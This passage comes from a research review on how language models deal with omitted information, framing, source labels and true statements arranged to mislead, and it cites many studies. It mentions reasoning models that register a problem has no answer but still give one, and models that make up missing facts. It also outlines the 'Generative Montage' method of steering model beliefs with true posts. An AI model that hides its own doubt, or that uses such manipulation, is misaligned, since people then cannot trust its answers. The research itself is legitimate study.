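| Faithfulness and completeness | score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The bottom four rows are stronger evidence than the top four that judges miss omissions, because only the judges in the bottom four were explicitly told to check for missing information. They still scored just 0.539 to 0.634 on omissions, compared with 0.792 to 0.939 on added or changed facts.

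For the best design, Fox and colleagues grouped the omissions by how much of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note. The judge scored 0.690 when nothing remained, 0.607 when a fragment did, and 0.526 when the note stated the whole fact under another heading. In the last case a careful reader could still find the fact, so passing the note is a smaller mistake, if it is one at all. The judge did a little better on clinically important facts, scoring 0.683 on critical facts, 0.586 on supporting ones and 0.568 on peripheral ones.

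All of these figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where there is no matching note without the omission to compare with. When the best design assessed notes one at a time, it flagged 8.3 per cent of those with an omission and 6.5 per cent of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged 40 to 42 per cent of the notes with omissions, but also 32 per cent of those without.

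Fox and colleagues reran two of the designs with a Gemini-family model and found a similar gap. The two designs scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered facts, but 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. On single notes, one of them did better than anything in the main test, catching about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms. The Gemini model can't run without reasoning, so the improvement could come from the reasoning or from the model itself. The main figures probably understate what a current judge could do with reasoning, and having the judge list the transcript's facts before checking them also helps. The researchers run a judge of this kind in production, so they have an interest in the subject, but their judge did no better (0.886 on added or altered facts and 0.518 on omissions).

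People may not share models' tendency to miss omissions more often than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. This is only a hint that the imbalance is specific to models, because the task was different and the physicians missed most of both.

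In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance outside medicine. They planted errors in answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers used by grading software, and had models review them. The models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. In one review condition, they caught missing items at a rate not clearly higher than their false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues point out that a reviewer can challenge an extra item because it is on the page, but has to redo the work of writing the list to find a missing one.

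They also found that models were much worse at writing a complete list than at judging whether a given item belonged on it. More encouragingly, when a simple rule defined the list, letting GPT-5.1 reason first cut that gap in F1 score from 0.259 to 0.008 (on a 0-to-1 scale). At least some incomplete lists therefore come from answering without reasoning first.

### When there is no full version to compare

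The valve buyer doesn't have the supplier's log, and a retrieval system that passes on only the *k* best-matching documents gives the model a partial record by design. If none of those documents mentions a burst valve, there may have been no burst, or the search may have missed the complaint. Which conclusion is justified depends on whether the record is complete, and *When Absence Is Evidence* tests whether models can tell the difference.

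The two examples in each of its 2,500 pairs ask the same question about the same facts and differ only in how they describe the record. One pair asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and none of the listed titles contains it. If the list is described as the official index of the whole conference, the right answer is no. If it is described as the top twenty results of a keyword search, the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

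Without further guidance, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" for 37.2 per cent of the inadequate records, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 40.8 per cent and Gemma-4-12B for 76.0 per cent. Spelling out the rule in the prompt lowered these rates to 26.9, 13.3 and 44.6 per cent. But Haiku also said "no" less often when the record justified it, and its error rate on the complete records rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent. Asking the models to be cautious or to check their own answers also mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

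The hardest records did not state whether they were complete, so a reader had to infer it from the type of source. The models correctly identified between 82 and 100 per cent of the complete records, depending on model and prompt, but never more than 28 per cent of the partial ones. They did better when a record was complete but covered the wrong thing, such as an index of only the main track of the conference. Without guidance, Haiku judged both records in a pair correctly 69 per cent of the time when one covered the wrong thing, compared with 26 per cent when one was partial. This suggests that a model might be more likely to detect that an audit covers the wrong plant than that a set of complaints is only a sample. All three models are fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

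Other tests also show models mishandling missing information. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave judge models claims to verify and let them answer that the evidence was insufficient. On the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC, the models gave that answer in only 69 per cent of the cases where it was correct. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes tasks that are impossible because the instructions contradict each other or necessary information is missing. Models, including GPT-5, handled the contradictions, which can be found in the text, far better. When information was missing, they often made it up instead of declining the task.

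### Filling the gap

When a model lacks a fact, its output can point out the gap or rest on an assumption. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini guess unstated requirements. They drew up 60 requirements for three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), left half of the relevant ones out of each prompt, and checked whether the output met them anyway. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the output met the unstated requirement more than 98 per cent of the time. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites this rate of successful guessing incorrectly, as the rate at which models silently supply values for omitted facts.

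How well the models guessed depended on the type of requirement, and that variation matters more here than the average. They guessed 70.7 per cent of the requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent of those that applied only in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. They filled gaps well when nearly everybody wants the same thing. Whether one supplier's valves failed last year is a different kind of gap, because a model that assumes the usual will assume that they worked.

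*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that models answer when they should not. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer as asked. In its opening example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers made other questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of mathematics problems. A good response declines to give a definite answer or points out what is missing.

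Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training cut the rate of proper abstention by 24 per cent on average, even on mathematics, where the training had improved accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing context. They also tended to express doubt in their intermediate steps but still give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to tell the user.

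Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards correct final answers teaches models always to give one. Both reasoning models date from early 2025 or before, and the result may not hold for current ones. A prompt describing when to abstain also helped considerably. Still, the result contrasts with the finding on GPT-5.1's lists, where the model had a rule to check candidates against and reasoning helped. Reasoning did harm when the answer depended on a fact missing from the context, possibly because the extra steps gave the model room to make one up.

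In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took definitions from an international standard, deleted a phrase from some and swapped words in others, and asked six model configurations whether each definition was correct. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". When the researchers deleted those last four words, GPT-5.2, with reasoning on, explained that the spare takes over when the primary element fails, and passed the definition as correct. It had filled in the missing phrase from its own knowledge without detecting the omission, and judged the completed definition instead of the one it was given.

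Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the same definition. Overall, it caught 48.4 per cent of the deletions and 83.2 per cent of the swapped words. In many of its mistakes, it had identified the missing detail but judged the definition adequate. The other five configurations caught between 87 and 94 per cent of the deletions, but they also rejected most of the correct definitions, so their high catch rates are weak evidence that they understood what was missing. Of the 69 altered definitions that every model accepted, 62 had a deleted phrase.

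Reading charitably is often right, and in this case the model restored the correct words. The habit is riskier when the writer has something to hide. For example, a supplier might write that its valves "passed an independent audit" when the audit took place at a different plant. A reader who silently adds "at the current plant" would miss the omission.

### Suspecting the sender

Nobody in these experiments gained from the omission. The lines missing from the poems were chosen at random, and the prompt attributed the gaps to a student's imperfect memory. Researchers chose which facts to remove from the clinical notes, and the judges had no reason to think anyone wanted them left out. The models in *When Absence Is Evidence* had to work out whether a record was complete, but not whether someone had left information out on purpose.

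*MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models a true statement that did not apply to the question, using only questions that each model answered correctly without help. The irrelevant statement led them to the wrong answer 29 per cent of the time on average. One model, OLMo-2-13B, raised that average considerably; the other five ranged from 16 to 26 per cent. An interested sender who could try several true statements and keep the most effective might well mislead the models more often, but the experiment did not include one.

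Very few experiments have someone with a stake in the outcome choose what a language model sees, so that the model has to allow for that. *Verification Required*, the persuasion game between two models, comes close, but its receiver can pay to check the sender's claims, which a buyer with only a supplier's report often can't do. Theorists have worked out in some detail how a receiver should respond to a self-interested sender's silence, but whether models respond that way is still largely unknown.

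## Experiments on wording and source

A supplier that leaves nothing out can still choose how to word its record ("99.7 per cent worked" or "0.3 per cent failed") and whose name to put beside each claim. The usual measure of the effect of wording is the framing gap, which is the difference in percentage points between how often a system makes a given choice under one wording of the facts and under another.

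### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Other participants were given the same choice in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Both programmes save 200 people on average, whichever wording is used. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues recount in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) that 72 per cent of people chose the certain programme under the first wording and 22 per cent under the second, a framing gap of 50 points.

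Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets, and that each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. As a rough illustration, suppose the felt value of *n* lives is √*n*. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so people choose the certain programme. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, 400 for certain feels like −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 feels like −16.3, so people choose the gamble.

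### Letting the model read more

A decision-support system usually receives more than two sentences of information. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested whether extra information reduces the effect of wording. They collected 11,519 choices from six models, all answering without reasoning. Four scenarios put 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, a reserve fund of $600,000, municipal equipment in a storm, and hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option always saved a third of the units, and the risky one saved either all or none. Each scenario appeared in both gain and loss wording, so differences between scenarios, such as people versus forests, could not be mistaken for an effect of wording.

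Seven information cards, with titles such as "Cost", "Timing", "Reliability" and "Worst case", gave further details of the two options. Depending on the condition, a model could read no cards or up to two, three or four. It saw the titles, selected cards to read, and then answered A or B. The table gives the results for the original and mirrored scenarios. Each percentage is based on 120 runs, except one based on 119. Chandramouli and Gernand calculated the gaps before rounding.

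| Model | Safe choices with no cards, gain / loss wording | Gap with no cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

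With no cards, all six models leaned the way people do, and four had larger gaps than people did in 1981. With two cards, every gap was smaller. Before most of the runs, Chandramouli and Gernand set a threshold of 10 points for a gap that matters in practice. They called a model "swayed" if its gap was at least that large and clearly different from zero, and "within threshold" only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two were within threshold, out of 18 combinations of model and card limit that included cards. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini were swayed at every limit, and GPT-4o-mini ended with a larger gap than it had with no cards.

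The smaller gaps in the other four rows may reflect one-sided cards rather than less sensitivity to wording. Most of what the cards added counted against the gamble, such as later timing, extra side effects and wider harm if it failed, and only the "Benefits" card pointed to an advantage. Under gain wording, the models with cards already chose the safe option at least 96 per cent of the time, so the gap could shrink only if they also chose it more often under loss wording. One-sided cards would produce that change even in a model that was still as sensitive to wording as before. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, so a model that opened the right two saw both wordings.

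The prompt format also changed. With no cards, a model answered in one turn, while with cards it first chose what to read and answered later. This alone might account for some of the drop between 0 and 2 cards, but comparing 2 cards with 4 avoids the problem. Over that range, the gap shrank by 6.7 to 12.5 points in four models but grew by 8.3 points in Qwen3 and 30 points in GPT-4o-mini. Under loss wording, GPT-4o-mini's safe choices fell from 60 to 34 per cent even as it read more material arguing against the gamble, so the slant of the cards did not cause the fall.

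For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from one scenario, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". The two models took the safe option there in 73 and 66 per cent of runs with cards, compared with at least 96.7 per cent in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, their gaps with cards were 3 points or less. The models may have reproduced the textbook answer to a familiar problem, or the mention of deaths may have caused the difference, but Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation. They also note that the two outbreak versions may not be exactly equivalent, because "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. A reader who assumes that some of the 400 might survive has been misled by the omission as much as by the framing.

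The gap also depended on the exact wording. With no cards, paraphrases that kept the numbers and the frame changed it by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. The result of a test that uses only one vignette therefore reflects that vignette's wording as well as the model.

The largest comparison in this area calls for caution. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two descriptions of an imaginary vote in which everyone alive picks A or B. Those who pick A always survive, and those who pick B die if B gets less than half the votes. One description opened by promising survival to anyone who chose A. The other described what would happen if most people chose A and if most chose B, and said that everyone would survive if most chose B. The models picked B in 4.3 per cent of trials under the first description and 68.8 per cent under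 the second. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models moved only from 25 to 35 per cent.

The two descriptions lead to the same outcomes, except in an exact tie, which the second does not cover, but they leave the reader to infer different things. The second never states that choosing A is safe. Wang and Zhang's 64.5-point gap shows that a writer's choice of which implication to state can have a large effect. The gap comes from a single pair of prompts, so it can't establish how often rewording has such an effect.

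### Advice about a single risk

A purchasing manager is more likely to ask a system whether to take one risky step than to ask it to choose between a certainty and a gamble. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 decisions of the first kind about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights, each with a 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent chance of a good outcome. The gain wording stated that chance, and the loss wording stated the chance that the good outcome would not happen. Seven models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

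The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 matched sets, or 32.4 per cent. Only 42 of these changes were between yes and no; the rest were to or from "uncertain". In 1,301 sets the model answered "uncertain" under gain wording and no under loss wording, and in another 681 it answered yes under gain wording and "uncertain" under loss wording. In these two patterns, which make up 92 per cent of the changes, the loss wording made the advice less favourable to the risky step.

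The loss wording in the advice experiment applied only to the step under consideration and made that step look worse. Tversky and Kahneman's loss wording made people *more* willing to gamble, but it applied to both programmes and turned the safe one into 400 certain deaths. The advice experiment is closer to what psychologists call attribute framing, which means describing one feature of one thing in a flattering or unflattering way. The supplier's 99.7 per cent is an example, so the advice experiment is probably the better guide to what the supplier can achieve.

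Random variation doesn't explain the changes. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that answers to different wordings disagreed 34.3 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per cent for repeated answers to the same wording. Stating both probabilities together removed most of this difference. Three people rated a sample of the full answers without knowing which wording had produced them. They found answers to the loss wording more alarming and more directive, by about 0.3 points on five-point scales.

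How much a shift to "uncertain" matters depends on how the buyer's company handles uncertain cases. If the company sends them to an engineer, the supplier gets a second review. If contracts renew automatically unless the system recommends against it, an "uncertain" result leads to renewal, just as a "yes" would.

The experiment measured consistency, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly. Most of the scenarios had no correct answer to compare responses with.

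### Reasoning models and conversational models

The models in the card experiment answered without reasoning, but many current systems reason by default. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models on choices between money gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They also gave the gambles to 360 people and calculated which choices would yield the highest average payoff.

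The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of the calculating agent. They hardly changed with the order of the options or with gain and loss framing. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational, had correlations below 0.5 and were sensitive to both order and framing. They were also more sensitive to framing than the human participants were. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaves like the conversational models, while the version of it trained for mathematics behaves like the reasoning models.

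The card experiment agrees with this where the two overlap, because GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were sensitive to wording in both. The advice experiment seems less consistent with it. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4 per cent of the sets and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6 per cent, slightly more than GPT-4.1-mini at 29.2 per cent. Framing had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices between money gambles, yet the model changed its advice in about a third of the sets. The difference probably comes from the task, since both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

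The money gambles and the advice experiment differ in at least three relevant ways. One is that arithmetic settles the money gambles, since one option always has the higher average payoff, but it doesn't settle whether a patient should accept a treatment with a 60 per cent chance of success. A model that recognises this as a 40 per cent chance of failure must still judge whether 60 per cent is enough, and the wording may affect that judgement. Another is that the money gambles allowed two answers, while the advice experiment allowed three, including "uncertain", which picks up small shifts that a forced choice would hide. If Zhang and colleagues had counted only reversals between yes and no, they would have reported a rate of 0.63 per cent.

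The remaining difference is in what "loss" means. Ge and colleagues score a model's consistency between frames as

*1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|*

where *p* is the share of runs in which the model picks a particular gamble. A model gets a perfect score if it picks that gamble every time in the gain version and never in the loss version. This makes sense if the loss version turns winnings into losses, because anyone who wants the larger average gain should avoid the larger average loss. But then the stakes have changed along with the words. Tversky and Kahneman changed only the words. The result is good evidence that reasoning models calculate equally well with gains and losses, and weaker evidence that they see through a rewording.

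The three studies don't contradict each other. One explanation that fits them all is that reasoning protects a model when a calculation can settle the question, though none of them tests this directly. A good test would be to give reasoning models the 1981 problem in an unfamiliar setting, because both programmes save 200 people on average and the calculation ends in a tie. Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models, partly because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to framing, which is unfortunate because the tasks are so different.

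In some conditions of the money experiment, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Every leading model's choices then moved away from those of the calculating agent. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but large for most of the open reasoning models. A model that handles "0.3 per cent failed" sensibly may therefore do worse with a log of individual valves. However, all of these results come from three basic pairs of gambles.

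### When the choice stays put and the probability moves

Jev, a decision-support model from TypeSafe AI, returns a choice and a set of probabilities for other software to act on, rather than written advice. Imperatrice and colleagues gave it the classic framing problem and an edited version, 500 times in each wording, with the options in both orders.

Judged by its choices, Jev was almost immune. In the classic problem it chose the certain option in all 500 responses under gain wording and in 485 of 500 under loss wording, a gap of 3 points where people had shown 50. But the probability that it gave the risky option rose by an average of 34.3 points when the wording changed from gains to losses. Jev also reports a confidence, which for two options is

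*c = 2p − 1*

where *p* is the probability of the chosen option. Its confidence was about 90 per cent under gain wording, so *p* was about 0.95. Under loss wording confidence fell to between 16 and 25 per cent, which puts *p* at roughly 0.6. Jev was still picking the certain option, but only just.

Software that reads only the choice would miss this. Software that reads the probability might treat the two wordings very differently. For example, a purchasing system that renews contracts automatically above 80 per cent confidence, and asks a person below it, would have renewed the contract in one case and asked for help in the other. A sender who could add a second small influence, such as a favourable order of options, could also change a choice at 0.6 much more easily than one at 0.95.

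In the edited version, all 1,000 choices favoured certainty, and the probabilities moved the other way, with loss wording lowering the probability of the risky option by an average of 10.7 points. This doesn't fit a general human-like tendency to gamble on losses. Jev's results on another famous puzzle give some reason to suspect that familiarity with the original problem affected its answers. The puzzle asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The job alone must be at least as likely. Jev got this right in all 500 responses to the original and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version. The 1981 problem is at least as well known, so a model's performance on it may be a poor guide to how the model handles a safety report.

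### Frames without gains and losses

Real slant usually takes forms other than describing outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. A writer can emphasise fairness or freedom, focus on this week or the next ten years, or make one option more vivid than another. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested these three kinds of rewriting on moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles, such as a duty to an employer and a duty to a friend. They identified which of two options a model preferred and then rewrote the text to favour the other, which is closer to what a motivated sender would do than the experiments above.

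They also measured how often the model changed its decision after a paraphrase meant to be neutral. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped after the slanted rewriting, then the percentage that flipped after a neutral paraphrase.

| Rewriting | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals to particular values | 39.9 / 18.0 | 36.3 / 21.4 | 47.2 / 21.5 |
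| Near or distant consequences | 30.2 / 23.3 | 23.0 / 15.9 | 37.9 / 19.8 |
| Vivid description | 17.4 / 18.5 | 8.6 / 11.3 | 14.0 / 14.0 |

These models changed between 11 and 23 per cent of their decisions when nobody was trying to influence them (the second number in each cell), so the paper's headline flip rate of 28.6 per cent, which is Llama's average, does not measure framing alone. Vivid description changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did. Time had a moderate effect overall and a large one in triage, where it flipped 56.0 per cent of Mistral's decisions, compared with 12.5 per cent for a paraphrase. Appeals to values had the largest effect in all three models.

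But the appeals to values may not have kept the facts the same. In Hwang and colleagues' illustration, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". This drops the mention of harm, which many readers would call an omission. A language model did most of the checking for preserved facts, and its scores agreed fairly well with human ones. Changed content may therefore explain some of the 15 to 26 point gap between the value-laden rewriting and the paraphrase. The three models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier, although Hwang and colleagues report similar patterns in larger and commercial models.

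### Putting a name to the claim

The same wording can also have a different effect when it is attributed to a different source. "The valves are safe" might come from the supplier, an inspector or a database, and the sender often decides which of these the reader sees. In the valve case, the supplier replies truthfully about an independent audit, but uses the auditor's credibility to address a question that the auditor never examined.

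In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested how attribution affects the answers of four recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They define sycophancy as a model's deference to a user's false belief. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, added one sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer, and varied only who endorsed it.

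The user had more influence than an unnamed acquaintance but much less than an expert, a textbook or several sources that agreed. Wrong answers from a lookup tool were among the most persuasive. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20, 50 or 90 per cent).

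Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, and the user's false belief influenced the answers about as strongly as before. This suggests that the models weren't just flattering the user. A defence against flattery would therefore not protect a decision-support system from a misleading document, which can work even when the model isn't flattering the supplier.

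Older models show a similar ranking. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four such models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, that friends, experts or other language models had already answered a yes-or-no question. The reported answer was right half the time, whichever group was named. The figures below are the share of model answers that matched the respondents' answer when all nine respondents were wrong.

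| Task | Nine experts | Nine language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a supplied passage | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Questions needing several steps of reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgements | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about the same influence as nine language models. Each figure includes some ordinary error, since the models got 10 to 12 per cent of the passage questions wrong with no outside opinion. The 16.0 per cent is only a little above that baseline. Experts roughly tripled the error rate, even though the model had the passage to consult. When an expert disagreed with another language model and the tested model changed its answer, it moved towards the expert in 81 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the task. When a friend replaced the expert, most changes were towards the other language model.

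The effect of an opinion on a model seems to depend on whose expertise backs it. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open-weight models on more than 42,000 factual questions, presenting opinions in 21 ways. Accuracy differed by no more than 2 points between users who called themselves experts and users who disclaimed any expertise. Attributing the wrong answer to an outside expert lowered accuracy by 16 points compared with giving no opinion. Attributing it to ChatGPT lowered accuracy less than attributing it to other outside sources. How confidently users stated an opinion also mattered. A supplier would therefore do better to cite an outside expert than to claim expertise itself.

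The most effective presentation announced what "we" think and then asked "What do we think the answer is?", which cut accuracy by 29 points, to 28 per cent. Seo and colleagues warn that this may have changed the task, because a model could take the question as a request to report the group's opinion. That reading seems quite natural, so the 29-point drop may not measure persuasion.

Repetition can outweigh the source of a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about invented people, buildings and companies. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. But when a table from a social media account appeared twice, both times from the same account, all 13 models preferred it to the government's table. When a table shown once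 was attributed to two different accounts, the models mostly stayed with the government's. Repeating the table therefore had more influence than adding a second account. A press release copied by ten trade websites could gain the same advantage in a retrieval system that doesn't remove duplicates.

### When deference is reasonable

A model that follows an expert into error has not necessarily reasoned badly. People consult experts because they are usually right, and Shapira and colleagues argue that one should judge a change of mind by the support available at the time and not by how the answer turned out. Bayes' rule makes this precise for a yes-or-no question. If a source is right with probability *a* whichever answer is true, hearing it answer "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by

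*a / (1 − a)*

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. A "yes" from a source that is right 90 per cent of the time should multiply those odds by 9, which raises the probability to 50 per cent. A "yes" from a source that is right half the time should change nothing. If nine independent sources are each right only 60 per cent of the time and all answer "yes", they should multiply the odds by 1.5 nine times, or by about 38 in total, which raises the probability to 81 per cent. If eight of the nine copied the other one, the odds should be multiplied by 1.5 only once, which raises the probability to 14 per cent.

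By this standard, much of the behaviour above is defensible. It's reasonable to give more weight to sources with better records, and to nine experts than to one. The models that followed nine wrong experts had no information showing that Bajaj and Tiganj had set the experts' accuracy at 50 per cent. But changing sides because the same account appears twice is clearly a mistake, since the second copy should leave the odds unchanged.

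Schuster and colleagues write that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that put newspapers above individuals would have favoured *Pravda*. Similarly, an injured worker may be a better source on a burst valve than the regulator's annual report.

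Making a model less deferential can also make it reject correct information. On a mix of questions that the models had first answered correctly or incorrectly, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 is much harder to mislead, but it also rejected many corrections that it should have accepted. Shapira and colleagues found that deference to users and acceptance of correct answers were also linked inside two smaller open models. They located 1,000 weights that supported deference to users and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users but also became less willing to accept correct answers from reliable sources, while their general abilities stayed about the same.

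A sender can exploit the label itself. The calculation above assumes that *a* is known, but a model that reads "a peer-reviewed reference gives the answer as B" has only that sentence to go on, and anyone can write it. In the experiment with the lookup tool, a user who merely reported the tool's answer moved most of the models nearly as far as the tool's actual output did. A system can verify that its own tool returned something, but not that a user or supplier is quoting the tool honestly, so a claim about where information came from deserves no more trust than the person making it. The label is evidence only when it is backed by provenance, a record of where the information came from and who handled it, that the sender could not have written.

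None of these four attribution experiments gave the source anything to gain. Game theory predicts that the same praise should count for less from a supplier than from an inspector with no stake in the contract, and a model could rank experts above friends without making that adjustment. An experiment could test for it by attributing the same sentence about valve safety to the supplier in half of the trials and to the inspector in the rest. The context would state who gets paid if the contract goes through.

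## Experiments on true statements arranged to suggest a false conclusion

A buyer who reads "we opened a new plant last year" and then "an independent auditor has passed our production" will probably conclude that the auditor passed the new plant. The supplier never claimed this, but put two true statements side by side and left the buyer to infer the link. This is close to paltering, except that the arrangement of the statements misleads the buyer, rather than any one statement.

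*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest test of whether language models supply such links. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) had already reported part of it and described the same method, called Generative Montage after the film technique. The Soviet director Lev Kuleshov showed that viewers attribute different emotions to the same neutral face depending on the images around it.

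### The officer outside the building

In January 2015, gunmen attacked the Paris offices of the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. A false rumour spread on Twitter that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer killed in the attack, had been the first victim. The attackers had killed journalists inside the building before they killed him.

Hu and colleagues' method produced a feed of seven posts about Merabet, an officer killed in an attack. The posts report that the attack has started, that an officer is present, that a hashtag with the officer's name is spreading, and that the officer's death is confirmed. None gives the order in which people died. A model given the feed still accepted that Merabet was the first victim, with the explanation that the "timeline suggests early encounter".

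Merabet comes early in the feed, and the model treated this as a sign that Merabet had died early in the attack. The order misleads only because the feed also leaves out the deaths inside the building, which would have ruled that conclusion out.

### Design and results

The material comes from Twitter posts about six events in 2014 and 2015: the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, a siege in a Sydney café, the protests in Ferguson, a shooting in Ottawa, the Germanwings crash, and Vladimir Putin's temporary absence from public view. For each rumour, copies of GPT-4.1-mini selected true material about the event, divided it into posts and put them in order. One copy checked the posts against the source material, estimated how strongly they suggested the rumour, and requested revisions. No post was allowed to present the rumour as established fact.

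A second model then read the feed without knowing the rumour, and reported its conclusion and its confidence in it. Hu and colleagues showed it the rumour only afterwards, and asked whether the feed supported it. The acceptance rate is the share of runs in which the model endorsed the claim. They tested 14 models, with five runs per claim, and report using 1,090 claims. The table shows nine of the models, with their overall rates and their rates for two of the events.

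| Model | All six events | *Charlie Hebdo* | Putin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% | 94.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 85.5% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 79.2% | 74.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 79.4% | 63.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7% | 76.9% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 79.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 77.1% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.4% | 54.7% | 31.0% |
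| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4% | 52.6% | 16.7% |

Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65 per cent of the claims; the exceptions are the last two in the table. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, is also the newest model in the study, and each generation of Haiku accepted fewer claims than the one before. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the larger models accepted fewer claims. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones accepted more, with the 14-billion-parameter version accepting 71.9 per cent. The study doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which might do much better.

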